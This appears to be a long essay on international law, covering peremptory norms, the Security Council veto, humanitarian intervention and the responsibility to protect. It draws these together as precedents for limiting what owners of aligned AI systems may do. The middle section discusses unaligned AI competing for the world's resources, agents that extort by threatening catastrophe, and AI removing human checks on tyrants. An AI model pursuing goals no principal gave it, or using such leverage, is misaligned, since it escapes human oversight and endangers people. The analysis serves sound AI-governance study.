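# Peremptory norms and the responsibility to protect as precedents for limiting what AI-empowered owners may do

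## Sovereignty, its limits, and the question about AI-empowered owners

Sovereignty is a state's legal authority over its own territory and people, free of outside command. International law starts from this principle, so a government may tax, legislate, and choose its economic system and allies without foreign permission. Peremptory norms, which bind every state and which no treaty can set aside, limit that freedom by forbidding a few acts, including genocide and torture. Since 2005, governments have also professed a responsibility to protect people from mass atrocities when their own state manifestly fails to do so. Lawyers and diplomats still disagree about who may enforce these limits and whether they have done much good.

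The argument bears on the newer question of what AI-empowered owners may not do, even with resources that are entirely their own, and who may step in. If engineers learn to build AI systems that reliably do what their owners want, each owner, whether a person, a company or a government, will gain a great deal of power, and some owners want terrible things.

### Sovereignty and force in the UN Charter

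The modern rules on sovereignty rest on the Charter of the United Nations, a treaty signed on 26 June 1945. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members, so the smallest island state has the same legal standing as China. Article 2(4) prohibits members from threatening or using force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state".

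The ban on force has two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, after an armed attack. The other exception is force authorised by the Security Council, to which the members gave primary responsibility for peace. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council may determine that a threat to the peace exists, order economic and diplomatic sanctions and, if it thinks those inadequate, take military action. Members have agreed to carry out its decisions, and their Charter duties prevail over their duties under any other treaty. Article 2(7) expressly exempts Chapter VII enforcement measures from its protection of domestic jurisdiction, so a government cannot invoke that protection against them.

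However, no article names mass atrocity as a ground for force. The Council can authorize force in response to a massacre inside one country only if it determines that the massacre threatens or breaches the peace. No article lets a state or regional alliance use force on that ground without the Council's authorization. The drafters intended members to keep troops on call for the Council under special agreements. States never concluded those agreements, so the Council has had to rely on governments willing to lend their armies.

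### The veto

The Council has fifteen members. Five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the other ten serve two-year terms. A decision on anything but procedure needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it.

The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed on the Security Council veto at Yalta in February 1945, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council. They had in mind the League of Nations, which had faltered without the United States and whose council could be blocked by any member. At San Francisco, smaller states objected that giving five states a veto contradicted the sovereign equality of all states. The American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto,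 but would have to add that they had torn up the Charter, and then he tore up his own copy of the draft.

The great powers' case for the veto went beyond self-interest. The veto lets each of them stop the others from overreaching, which removes one way a war between them could start. But it also prevents the Council from acting against any of the five, or against a state that one of them chooses to shield.

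*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes by the five permanent members of the Security Council in the official record as of 7 April 2026: 156 by the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 by the United States, 30 by Britain, 22 by China and 18 by France. Britain and France have cast none since December 1989. The United States has most often used its veto to protect Israel. Russia has blocked eighteen drafts on Syria since 2011, ten of them with China.

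Blocking resolutions can also produce results that nobody proposed. Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that on 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft that would have backed Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and closed the UN's peacekeeping mission there the following April. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then won only three votes. The 35-year-old mission's mandate ran out the next day, though neither draft would have ended it so soon.

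Attempts to limit the veto have mostly relied on promises. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily refrain from using it in cases of mass atrocity. The proposal has the support of 107 states, but France is still the only permanent member among them. Under a code of conduct from the same year, states pledge not to vote against credible drafts to stop atrocities. It is supported by 130 member states, including Britain and France but not the other three permanent members. Since 2022 the General Assembly, where all members sit and nobody has a veto, must meet within ten working days of each veto unless it is already in emergency session on the matter. It met on 1 October 2026 after China and Russia had blocked a panel of experts on Iran sanctions, and its president conceded that the procedure "cannot substitute" for effective Council action, according to Global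 Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The Assembly can recommend measures, including force under the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, but it cannot compel anyone to carry them out.

The Charter has always limited the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on the dispute's peaceful settlement. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance up to 1951 and sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Abolishing the veto would take a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

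### Treaty, custom and the two courts in The Hague

A treaty binds the states that join it. Custom, the other main source of international law, binds states in general, whether or not they have signed anything. It forms when states follow a settled practice and believe the law requires it.

The duty of states to stay out of one another's affairs is a rule of customary international law. The UN Charter does not spell it out, and Article 2(7) restrains only the UN itself. The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* did most to define the duty. The case concerned American support for the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The judges held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion on matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system. Arming and training the contras broke this rule,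 but stopping aid to Nicaragua, cutting its sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposing a trade embargo did not. States may also give food and medicine to people in need, provided they do not discriminate among them.

The judges also had to explain why the rule survives even though states intervene rather often. They looked at the reasons governments gave. The United States had defended its policy on political grounds, but its only legal argument was the old exception of collective self-defence. No state had claimed a new legal right to help a worthy opposition overthrow its government, and without such a claim, an intervention that breaks the rule does not change it. The same test governs humanitarian intervention, the use of force by outside states, without the target government's consent, to stop grave abuses. A bombing campaign with humane motives changes the law only if states assert a right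 to conduct it and other states come to share that view. The International Court of Justice had been wary of such rights since 1949, when it warned that a right of intervention would be "reserved for the most powerful States".

That court, the ICJ, is the UN's principal judicial organ. It decides disputes between states and gives advisory opinions when the General Assembly, the Security Council or an authorised agency requests them. Every UN member is a party to its statute, but the court can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented, in a treaty, in a general declaration or for that particular case. Members undertake to comply with judgments against them. If one does not, the winning side may turn to the Security Council, where any permanent member, including one that lost the case, can veto measures to enforce the judgment.

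The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a separate institution that tries individuals. Neither court can try a company. States created the ICC through a 1998 treaty, the Rome Statute, and it has operated since 2002. Its judges can convict people of genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Unless the Security Council refers a situation to it, the ICC can generally act only if the crime took place in a state that has accepted its jurisdiction or the accused is a national of such a state. It takes a case only where national courts are unwilling or unable to act, and it has no police of its own.

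### What aligned AI leaves in the hands of its owners

From here on, a "principal" is the person, company or state whose wishes an AI system carries out. A principal's "holdings" are the resources, territory and computing power it controls, and they are sovereign when no outsider has a say in their use. Hardly any private holdings are sovereign today. A data centre, for example, is in some state's territory, and that state can tax it, inspect it or shut it down.

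Much of the writing on AI risk is about unaligned systems, which pursue goals no principal gave them. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, looked at a more hopeful situation, in which humans also have aligned AI systems. If humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, the humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the hundred players can expect a hundredth of whatever there is to win, and the humans together can expect 99%.

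The argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, depends on the strategy-stealing assumption. This assumption holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence that they can use for whatever they later decide they want. The clearest example is making money, where an aligned AI does what the unaligned one does, but the proceeds go to the humans.

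Christiano treats the assumption as a good enough approximation rather than strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that nobody manages to align AI at all. Some of the others depend on what the players care about. For example, an agent that would not mind the end of the world can threaten to cause it unless it gets half of everything, and people who want to live have no equivalent threat. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds "locust-like" agents, which burn resources just to expand faster. That strategy is useless to anyone who wants the resources for something other than expansion.

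But suppose the assumption holds. Nothing in the symmetry argument depends on the humans being decent. Each principal keeps a share in proportion to what it held at the start, and the cruel and the reckless keep theirs along with everyone else. Take a principal with a thousandth of the world's resources who would like to use them to torment people. If the total grows a thousandfold, that principal ends up with as much as the whole world had at the beginning. (Starting shares are also very unequal, and the argument does nothing to even them out.)

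Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, noticed that people used "strategy-stealing assumption" to mean both that humans keep their influence and that things then turn out all right. The second claim does not follow from the first. He also worried that an AI that respects its user's ordinary mistakes will serve that user much worse than one that understands what the user really wants. This concern matters more for reckless principals than for cruel ones.

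It is hard to say how many principals would be dangerous. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith notes that putting humans in charge of the future leaves open which humans, and gives Stalin as an example of someone who would probably steer it badly. Some people hope that nearly everyone would reach similar values after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, though he also expects that a great many people would use vast power far better than an indifferent machine would. He takes seriously the objection that it is foolish to fight over whose values win while AI may still kill everyone. But there would still be some people like Stalin under the optimistic view, and a rule against the worst acts is worth having even if only a few principals would commit them.

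AI could also make a bad principal less dependent on other people. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. For example, a guard does the work of protecting a child, and the parents' care for the child directs that work. A tyrant today depends on guards, clerks and pilots who have their own values and sometimes refuse. If AI systems do the labour and simply carry out their principal's wishes, that check disappears.

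### Why look to international law

A proportional share held on these terms looks much like sovereignty. A state can be sovereign without being good or showing its neighbours that it uses its territory well. They may trade with it or shun it, but they may not coerce it. A principal whose share nobody can take is in a similar position, at least where its holdings lie beyond the reach of any government or where the principal is itself a government. But sovereignty is a legal status that other states recognise, whereas a share may be only what its holder managed to keep.

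Domestic law also restricts owners, often severely, but it does so through a state with authority over them. International law developed among states that had no authority above them and had promised to leave one another alone, but still wanted to forbid one another certain acts. Christiano says near the end of his post that a human majority need not limit itself to copying a minority's strategies, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. Lawyers have argued over when such intervention is allowed and what prevents abuse of the power to intervene. Some proposals for AI take a similar form, such as a nightwatchman AI, a superintelligent enforcer that would uphold a short universal code in each settlement and otherwise leave it alone.

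A precedent can show that a kind of rule is possible. If governments that guard their independence have accepted that some acts are forbidden even when they consent to them, then sovereign actors can accept such rules. The record shows how a rule can fail, because a powerful member blocks enforcement, someone invokes the rule in bad faith, or nobody will pay for a rescue. It also shows how many lives are lost and how much money is spent when outsiders do act. But no precedent can prove that a rule that worked among states would hold among principals with far greater power.

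The evidence varies in kind and quality. Treaties and UN resolutions record what states have formally accepted, which may differ greatly from what they do. Court judgments document breaches, but only those that led to a finding against a state or a prison sentence. Case histories of interventions, and of massacres that nobody stopped, describe motives and consequences in detail, but historians can rarely be sure what would have happened otherwise. Statistical comparisons of many countries have a similar problem, because states that join a treaty already differ from those that don't. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what participants read about the law. Researchers can then isolate its effect on opinion, but not its effect on what governments do.

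## Legal texts: what a peremptory norm forbids and what follows from a breach

States can agree to set aside most rules of international law between themselves, which lawyers call derogation. For example, customary law protects diplomats from arrest, but two governments could validly agree to let each prosecute the other's envoys. States cannot derogate from peremptory norms, also called *jus cogens*.

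The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs how states make, interpret and end treaties. Article 53 defines a peremptory norm as a norm of general international law that "the international community of States as a whole" accepts and recognises as one "from which no derogation is permitted". Only a later norm of the same character can modify it. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. Under Article 64, if a new peremptory norm emerges, any existing treaty that conflicts with it becomes void and terminates. Neither article lists which norms are peremptory.

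The fullest official guide to the subject is the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022). The Commission is a body of 34 legal experts whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law. Its guide consists of 23 "draft conclusions", a commentary and an annex. The guide is not legally binding by itself.

### From forbidden treaties to Article 53

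Alfred Verdross, an Austrian jurist, made an early case for peremptory norms in *Forbidden Treaties in International Law* (1937). National courts refuse to enforce immoral contracts, and he argued that the same principle must apply to treaties. In his view, a treaty was immoral if it stopped a state from doing what any state must do, such as keeping order or caring for its people. So a government could not validly promise another state that it would close its own hospitals, or cut its police until they could no longer protect anyone.

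Verdross was a member of the Commission in the 1960s, when it was drafting the law of treaties. In 1963 the Dutch delegate at the UN cited the Munich Agreement of 1938, which gave Germany part of Czechoslovakia, as one of the few treaties that had come to seem contrary to international public order. The Commission's 1966 draft declared such treaties void but gave no test for recognising a peremptory norm. It also listed no examples, because the drafters feared that naming some norms would cast doubt on the rest.

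Governments debated the draft in Vienna in 1968 and 1969. Most supported the principle, but the French delegate complained that the article gave no guidance on recognising a peremptory norm, and the Norwegian delegate foresaw serious disputes with no effective way to settle them. The conference added the words about acceptance by the international community of states "as a whole". The chair of its drafting committee explained that a very large majority would be enough, so one government's refusal could not block a norm. The conference also let either side take a dispute over a peremptory norm to the ICJ, but some states have since opted out of that clause. France voted against the convention and has never joined it.

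### How a norm qualifies

The Commission's test has two criteria. First, the rule must belong to general international law, which applies to all states. Most candidates for peremptory status meet this criterion through custom, although the Commission did not rule out treaties and general principles of law as a basis. Second, states must accept that the rule permits no derogation. This is a separate criterion because states can all agree that a rule is law and still believe that any two of them may waive it.

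Only the views of states count. Canada suggested including international and non-governmental organisations, but the Commission gave them only a supporting role. States need not be unanimous, but acceptance must come from "a very large and representative majority". Park (2022) told the Commission in *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* that its drafting committee had added the word "representative" in the final round. The majority must span regions, legal systems and cultures. The Commission set no percentage and described the assessment as qualitative.

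Evidence that a norm is peremptory can come from official statements, constitutions, legislation, court decisions or votes at the UN. The standard is high. In *Buell v. Mitchell* (2001), an American appeals court rejected a death-row prisoner's argument that a peremptory norm forbade his execution, noting that only 61 countries, about 32 per cent of the total, had completely abolished the death penalty.

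The annex lists eight norms. Six prohibit aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture. The other two are the basic rules of international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, and the right of self-determination, a people's right to choose its own political status. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits much that people would consider fundamental. The right to education, for instance, is not peremptory, though a government that kept one racial group out of its schools might still breach the peremptory norm against racial discrimination.

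States can in principle change a peremptory norm, but doing so is extremely hard in practice. A new custom that conflicts with a peremptory norm does not come into existence unless the international community of states accepts it as peremptory from the start. The same very large majority that made the norm would have to replace it.

### Conflicting treaties, objections and Security Council resolutions

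A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm from the outset is void as a whole, including any harmless clauses. The parties must undo, as far as possible, whatever they did in reliance on the offending clause. If the norm emerges after the treaty, the treaty ends only from that date, and its other clauses can survive if they work on their own, the offending clause was not an essential basis of the parties' consent, and continuing would not be unjust.

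Peremptory norms also bind states that objected to them from the beginning. Ordinary custom, by contrast, exempts a "persistent objector", a state that opposes a rule while it is forming and keeps opposing it. Objections can still prevent a rule from becoming peremptory, because resistance from several states may show that the rule lacks the very large majority of states it needs.

A state also cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm with the defences available in other fields, such as necessity or the injured state's consent. This holds even when the state it acts against has itself breached a peremptory norm. The Commission's example is that one genocide cannot justify a counter-genocide.

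The most contentious consequence concerns the Security Council, whose binding decisions normally prevail over other treaty obligations. The Commission concluded that these decisions create no obligation to the extent that they conflict with a peremptory norm. Britain replied that no state practice supports a right to refuse a binding resolution on this ground. Russia warned that governments could misread the passage in a way that would undermine the Council. The Commission thought an open conflict highly unlikely and advised states to look first for a reading of the resolution that avoids one. Its position has some judicial support. In a 2007 case about UN sanctions on the businessman Youssef Nada, Switzerland's highest court held that peremptory norms limit the duty to apply Council resolutions. The court upheld the sanctions because it did not consider the procedural rights Nada invoked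 to be peremptory.

Critics have worried since the 1960s that a government might declare an inconvenient treaty void to escape its obligations. The Commission therefore recommends that a state invoking a peremptory norm against a treaty or other rule notify the states concerned in writing and normally wait at least three months before acting. If one of them objects, they should try to settle the dispute peacefully. If they have not settled it within twelve months and the objecting state offers to go to the ICJ, the first state should not act until the dispute is resolved. The procedure is only a recommendation because the Commission could not impose the convention's dispute clauses on states that never accepted them.

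### What other states may and must do

In most disputes only the injured state can complain. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the ICJ recognised an exception for obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to every other state, such as those that outlaw aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. States not themselves injured may therefore complain of a breach. They can demand that the breach stop, ask for guarantees against repetition and claim reparation for the victims, though not for themselves. All peremptory norms create obligations *erga omnes*, but some obligations *erga omnes*, such as the duty to preserve the environment of the high seas, are not peremptory.

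The right to complain does not guarantee a hearing, since a court still needs jurisdiction over the state concerned. States also face no penalty for leaving the right unused. The Commission therefore adds duties that apply to every state when a breach is "serious", meaning a gross or systematic failure to respect the norm. States must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it, and they must cooperate to end the breach by lawful means.

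The duty of non-recognition can have practical effects. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq seized Kuwait Airways' aircraft and transferred them to Iraqi Airways by decree. Britain's House of Lords later refused to treat the decree as valid. But non-recognition can hurt the people it is meant to help. When the ICJ advised in 1971 that South Africa's rule over Namibia was illegal, it made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, so that Namibians would not lose their legal papers.

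The duty to cooperate is newer and less certain. In 2001 the Commission doubted whether the duty was already law. By 2022 the Commission was satisfied that it was, largely because of two ICJ advisory opinions, on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory (2004) and on the Chagos Islands (2019). Neither opinion explicitly mentioned peremptory norms, but the Commission inferred that the judges had them in mind, since the obligations discussed were owed to all and the norms involved are peremptory.

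The Commission then concluded, rather boldly, that when an international organisation has discretion to act against a serious breach, its members must try to get it to act. On this reasoning, a permanent member of the Security Council that vetoes a measure against genocide may be breaking the law, although the Commission does not say so.

"Lawful means" requires states responding to a breach of a peremptory norm to follow the rest of international law, including the ban on aggression, which is itself on the list. A government therefore cannot justify an invasion simply by pointing to torture or genocide in the country it invades. The exact scope of this obstacle is unclear. In 1966 the Commission called the Charter's law on the use of force a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule, but the 2022 annex mentions only aggression, which is narrower. If the whole ban on force is peremptory,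 a customary right of humanitarian intervention could emerge only if a very large majority of states accepted that right as peremptory too.

### A treaty to hand over prisoners for torture

Suppose two states sign a treaty. The first will hand over fifty prisoners, and the second will torture them and share what they reveal. In return, the second will lower its tariffs on the first state's grain.

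The whole treaty is void, including the part about grain. If the first state backs out, the second has no legal claim against it. Both must undo what they did under the torture clause as far as they can, which would presumably include getting the surviving prisoners out of the cells. They need not reverse the tariff cuts, because the duty covers only what was done under the torture clause. Neither can defend the torture by arguing that the other consented, or that it needed the information to stop an attack. Any third state may demand that the torture end and claim reparation for the prisoners. If the torture is systematic, third states must not help to maintain the situation. In 2005 the House of Lords cited these duties when it barred British courts from using evidence obtained through torture abroad.

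Governments are more likely to use an ordinary extradition treaty that does not mention torture. That treaty remains valid. Under the Commission's rule, however, states must interpret and apply other law consistently with peremptory norms as far as possible, so the first state should refuse to surrender anyone who would face torture. The annex lists the ban on torture but not the separate ban on sending people to places where they risk it. That second ban appears in the UN Convention against Torture, and whether it is also peremptory is still debated.

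Voiding a treaty removes the legal duty to hand over the prisoners, but it does not stop two willing governments from transferring them anyway. Their intelligence services could arrange the transfer by telephone, leaving no treaty to void. The torture would be just as illegal, but someone would still have to find out about it, and the prisoners would need a court that could hear their case.

The closest real case concerns an eighteenth-century agreement between the Dutch and the Saramaka, a community in Suriname descended from people who had escaped slavery. Among other things, the Saramaka undertook to capture escaped slaves and return them. In 1993 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that the agreement, if it was a treaty, would be void because it conflicted with a peremptory norm. Slavery in Suriname had ended 130 years earlier, so the court's statement came far too late to help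 anyone.

### The fight over the list

In 2022 the Commission asked the General Assembly to attach the draft conclusions to a resolution and commend them to states. *UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms of General International Law* (Tladi, 2024) describes what happened next. Dire Tladi prepared the drafts as the Commission's special rapporteur and now sits on the ICJ. He is not a neutral witness, but the negotiations took place behind closed doors and his account of them is the most detailed.

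Most governments welcomed the work. Only Armenia rejected the basic method, arguing that peremptory norms rest on "the moral law" and not on state practice. Others objected to the passage on Security Council decisions, or to a statement that the norms protect "fundamental values". Governments disagreed mainly about the annex.

The main complaints, all of which Morocco made, were that the Commission had not applied its own test to the eight norms, that some of them did not belong on the list, and that others were missing. Tladi replies that the annex is only meant to list norms that the Commission "has previously referred to" as peremptory. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but if so, the annex cannot settle whether a disputed norm qualifies. Citing scholars' lists of peremptory norms in support can be circular, because those lists often rely on an earlier one by the Commission.

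Some of the eight norms have much stronger independent support than others. The ICJ has confirmed that the bans on genocide and torture are peremptory. Self-determination was the most contentious norm in the negotiations, and the most vocal governments at the first meeting included Israel, Morocco, China and Cameroon, each of which has difficulties with that right. The ICJ has since strengthened the Commission's case, at least partly, by holding in its 2024 advisory opinion on the occupied Palestinian territory that self-determination is peremptory in cases of foreign occupation.

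Australia proposed a compromise that would have attached the draft conclusions to the resolution without mentioning the annex in its text. The negotiators used a silence procedure, under which a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline. China, Morocco and Cameroon objected because of the annex, and Russia objected for a different reason. South Africa and Sierra Leone then objected as well, but only to protect their negotiating position. A United Nations summary of the debate records Portugal's complaint that consensus "cannot be used as a veto". In December 2022 the Assembly postponed the matter for a year.

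The compromise that followed was weaker. The draft resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2023), takes note of the draft conclusions, the annex and the range of comments that governments had made. It does not attach the text of the conclusions or commend it to anyone. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Sixth Committee* (2023) records that its legal committee, on which all members sit, adopted the draft resolution without a vote on 17 November 2023. China, Morocco, Cameroon, India and Britain were among those that then explained their positions. The draft conclusions therefore remain the Commission's own work, which governments have noted but not endorsed.

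Tladi points out that fuller approval would not have changed their legal status, and that all four objectors face accusations of breaching norms on the list. He also argues that four states, or even ten, could not undo a norm that a very large majority accepts. That seems right. But the other governments' silence shows only that they could accept a resolution taking note of the text, which is weak evidence that each of them regards all eight norms as peremptory.

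### Why the norms bind states that reject them

Armenia's objection raised the question of how a norm can bind a state that refuses to accept it, if states make international law by consent. Lawyers have never settled this question.

Those who base the norms on consent answer that states have agreed to the system, if not to every rule in it. Governments accepted in Vienna that a very large majority could establish a norm, and many have since said that persistent objectors get no exemption. This answer fits the Commission's method well. It works less well for a state like France, which voted against the convention, or for a hypothetical state that rejected both the norm and the way of making it, because "consent" then means little more than the agreement of other states.

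Natural lawyers, Verdross among them, answer more simply that torture and slavery are wrong whatever governments think, and that no agreement between states can make them lawful. This explains why a state that dissents is still bound, but it gives judges little help when people disagree about what morality requires. It also offers no obvious reason to count how many states accept a norm. The Commission drew on both sides, describing these norms as protecting fundamental values but leaving states to identify the norms.

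Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent proposed a third answer in *A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens* (2009). A fiduciary is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit, as a trustee or a parent does. Criddle and Fox-Decent drew on Immanuel Kant's account of parenthood, in which parents must care for their child because they brought it into the world without its consent. States likewise hold power over people who mostly never agreed to it. On this view, that power is legitimate only if the state treats its people as ends in themselves, so a government that enslaves or tortures them is acting outside its authority. Peremptory norms are therefore part of what sovereignty means, and they bind states without their consent.

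The theory is most convincing about how a state treats its own population. It is less convincing about why a trustee for one people should owe anything to another, as the ban on aggression requires. In a later book, *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), Criddle and Fox-Decent answered that states are also joint trustees for humanity as a whole. That extends the theory to foreigners, but a state's relationship to all of humanity is much less like a parent's relationship to a child.

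The choice of theory would matter for owners with powerful AI. If the norms depend on acceptance by states, private owners have no say in making them, and owners beyond the reach of any state would have to agree on their own rules. If the duty comes from holding power over people, an owner with complete control over the people living on its holdings would have that duty immediately, whether or not anyone called the owner a state.

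### The limits of legal texts as evidence

Erika de Wet, in *Jus Cogens and Obligations Erga Omnes* (2013), argues that peremptory status has had little direct effect. Almost no treaties openly conflict with the norms, and judges tend to interpret the norms narrowly enough to avoid a clash with other rules, such as states' immunity from foreign courts.

The International Law Commission agrees that states have rarely used Article 53 to invalidate a treaty. It says this is because states do not generally make treaties that conflict with peremptory norms. This may be true, but a government that wanted to arrange torture would be unlikely to put it in a treaty even without the rule. We would therefore expect such treaties to be absent whether or not the rule made a difference, and we cannot determine from legal texts alone whether it did.

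A norm can also affect a treaty without voiding it, so a count of void treaties would miss some of its effects. In 2016 the European Union's highest court held that a trade agreement with Morocco could not be understood to include Western Sahara, which Morocco largely controls. The court relied partly on the Sahrawi people's right to self-determination. The agreement stayed in force but covered less territory than Morocco wanted.

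Most governments have accepted, at least in principle, that a large majority of states can bind one that dissents, and that states cannot exempt themselves from a peremptory norm by agreement among themselves. They accepted this more easily because the texts leave so much of the enforcement to those same governments. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the ICJ acknowledged that calling a situation illegal "does not by itself put an end to" it, and Namibia did not become independent until 1990.

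## Legal texts: humanitarian intervention and the responsibility to protect

States must cooperate to end serious breaches of peremptory norms, but only by lawful means. The Security Council can authorise force only if no permanent member vetoes it. A few governments have argued that when a veto blocks the Council, a state may use force on its own to stop atrocities abroad. Most governments reject that claim. The responsibility to protect (R2P) began as an attempt to replace the claim with something they could accept.

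### The British case for acting without the Council

On 14 April 2018 British, American and French forces struck chemical weapons sites in Syria, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. The Council had not authorised the strikes, and Syria had not attacked any of the three countries. The UK government's *Syria action* (2018), a short legal paper published the same day, relied entirely on humanitarian intervention. It set three conditions:

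1. Convincing evidence, which the international community generally accepts, must show extreme and large-scale suffering that needs urgent relief.
2. It must be objectively clear that lives cannot be saved in any practicable way without force.
3. The force must be necessary and proportionate to the relief of that suffering, and limited in time and scope to that purpose.

In August 2013 the UK government had already said it could act against Syria's chemical weapons on this basis even if the Council was blocked, though Parliament then voted against military action. In the UK government's *PM statement on Syria* (2018), Theresa May told Parliament that the same three criteria had justified Britain's part in the Kosovo campaign.

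The best argument for the doctrine is that without it, a government can massacre its own people and no other state may lawfully intervene, as long as one permanent member of the Security Council protects that government. Russia had vetoed an investigation of chemical attacks in Syria that week. The British paper also noted that diplomacy, sanctions and an American strike in 2017 had all failed to stop the attacks.

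But the government that wants to use force also decides whether it has met the conditions. Britain said the first was satisfied, but Russia and Syria denied that the Syrian army had used chemical weapons in Douma, and international inspectors had not yet reached the site. In 2023 the inspectors concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine, and they put the dead at 43. Britain had said up to 75. Britain also cited more than 400,000 deaths in the war as evidence of humanitarian distress, but the strikes were aimed only at chemical weapons, which had caused a small fraction of those deaths.

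Dapo Akande (2018), an Oxford international lawyer, concluded in a legal opinion that the strikes were unlawful and would not have met even the government's own tests. He noted that Britain had recently used force on each of the three generally accepted grounds: self-defence against Islamic State in Syria, Council authorisation in Libya and the host government's consent in Iraq. None of these grounds applied to the strikes. *Exploring the UK's Doctrine of Humanitarian Intervention* (Newman, 2021) also describes the British position as at odds with prevailing legal doctrine.

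Supporters sometimes reply that the Charter bans force only against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence", so a rescue that doesn't take land or topple a government is allowed. Few states accept this reading. The drafters added those words to reassure small states, not to create an exception. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice also said that force was not an appropriate way to ensure respect for human rights.

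The doctrine could still become customary law, but very few states have asserted it. Belgium defended the Kosovo bombing on this ground before the same court in 1999, and Denmark has endorsed the doctrine. The United States has joined such operations without claiming a general legal right to conduct them. When Russia asked the Council to condemn the 2018 strikes, only China and Bolivia voted with it, and eight members voted against. The vote shows that many governments would tolerate this operation, but not that they accepted a right to repeat it.

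Even Britain prefers legal grounds other than humanitarian intervention when it has them. In March 2026 it let American forces use its bases to attack Iranian missile launchers. In its published legal summary, the government justified this as collective self-defence of Gulf allies and protection of British nationals, as Human Rights Watch (2026) noted in a letter to the Attorney General.

Some lawyers take a middle position and call a rare, well-founded humanitarian intervention "illegal but legitimate". They would keep the ban on force and let other governments decide how harshly to react to a breach. This avoids giving every state a legal argument for invading its neighbours. But rescuers would have to break the law, and everyone else would have to guess which breaches will be forgiven.

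### The governments that reject it

The Group of 77's *Declaration of the South Summit* (2000) was the clearest collective rejection of humanitarian intervention. Leaders of more than 130 developing countries and China issued it in Havana in April 2000, a year after the intervention in Kosovo. They said that "the so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention" had no basis in the UN Charter or in general principles of law, and that humanitarian aid should go to a country only at its request or with its approval. Many of these countries were former colonies, and the leaders also deplored a 1998 air attack on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan.

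China repeated the point in a 2005 position paper on UN reform. It accepted that a massive humanitarian crisis was a legitimate international concern, but held that any response must follow the Charter and that the Council must decide. Russia also insists on Council authorisation, although it has used humanitarian claims to justify attacking its neighbours.

States that rejected unilateral intervention could still accept other kinds. In July 2000, three months after the Havana summit, African leaders adopted the founding treaty of the African Union. Article 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if the assembly of all its members decides to. These states thus consented in advance to intervention by a body in which each of them had a vote.

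This is the nearest thing in existing law to sovereign owners agreeing beforehand on when the others may step in, but the Union has never used the power. It came closest in December 2015, when its Peace and Security Council proposed sending 5,000 troops to Burundi. Burundi's government objected, and the Union's leaders dropped the plan a few weeks later. It is also unsettled whether the Union could use force under Article 4(h) without the UN Security Council's approval.

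### Sovereignty as responsibility

Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat, became the UN's representative for internally displaced people in 1992. Internally displaced people have fled their homes but not their country, so they depend on a government that may be the one they are fleeing. Deng had no power to compel governments to let him in. He told them that he respected their sovereignty, and that the best way to protect it was to look after their own people or accept help.

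He and four colleagues developed the idea in *Sovereignty as Responsibility* (1996). They argued that a government earns the right to be left alone by meeting basic standards of care for its population. A government that cannot meet them should invite outside help, and one that refuses help while large numbers of people suffer or die should expect other states to become involved. The argument was useful in negotiations because it gave a government something to do other than defend itself against an accusation. It was less clear about who would judge that a government had failed.

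In 1999 and 2000, Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, asked member states how they should respond to another Rwanda or Srebrenica if humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. In response, Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, a twelve-member panel led by Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat.

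Its report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), replaced the intervener's "right" with a responsibility owed to the people in danger. That responsibility falls first on their own state. If a population is suffering serious harm and the state is unwilling or unable to stop it, "the principle of non-intervention yields to the international responsibility to protect". The commission divided the responsibility to protect into preventing atrocities, reacting to them and rebuilding afterwards.

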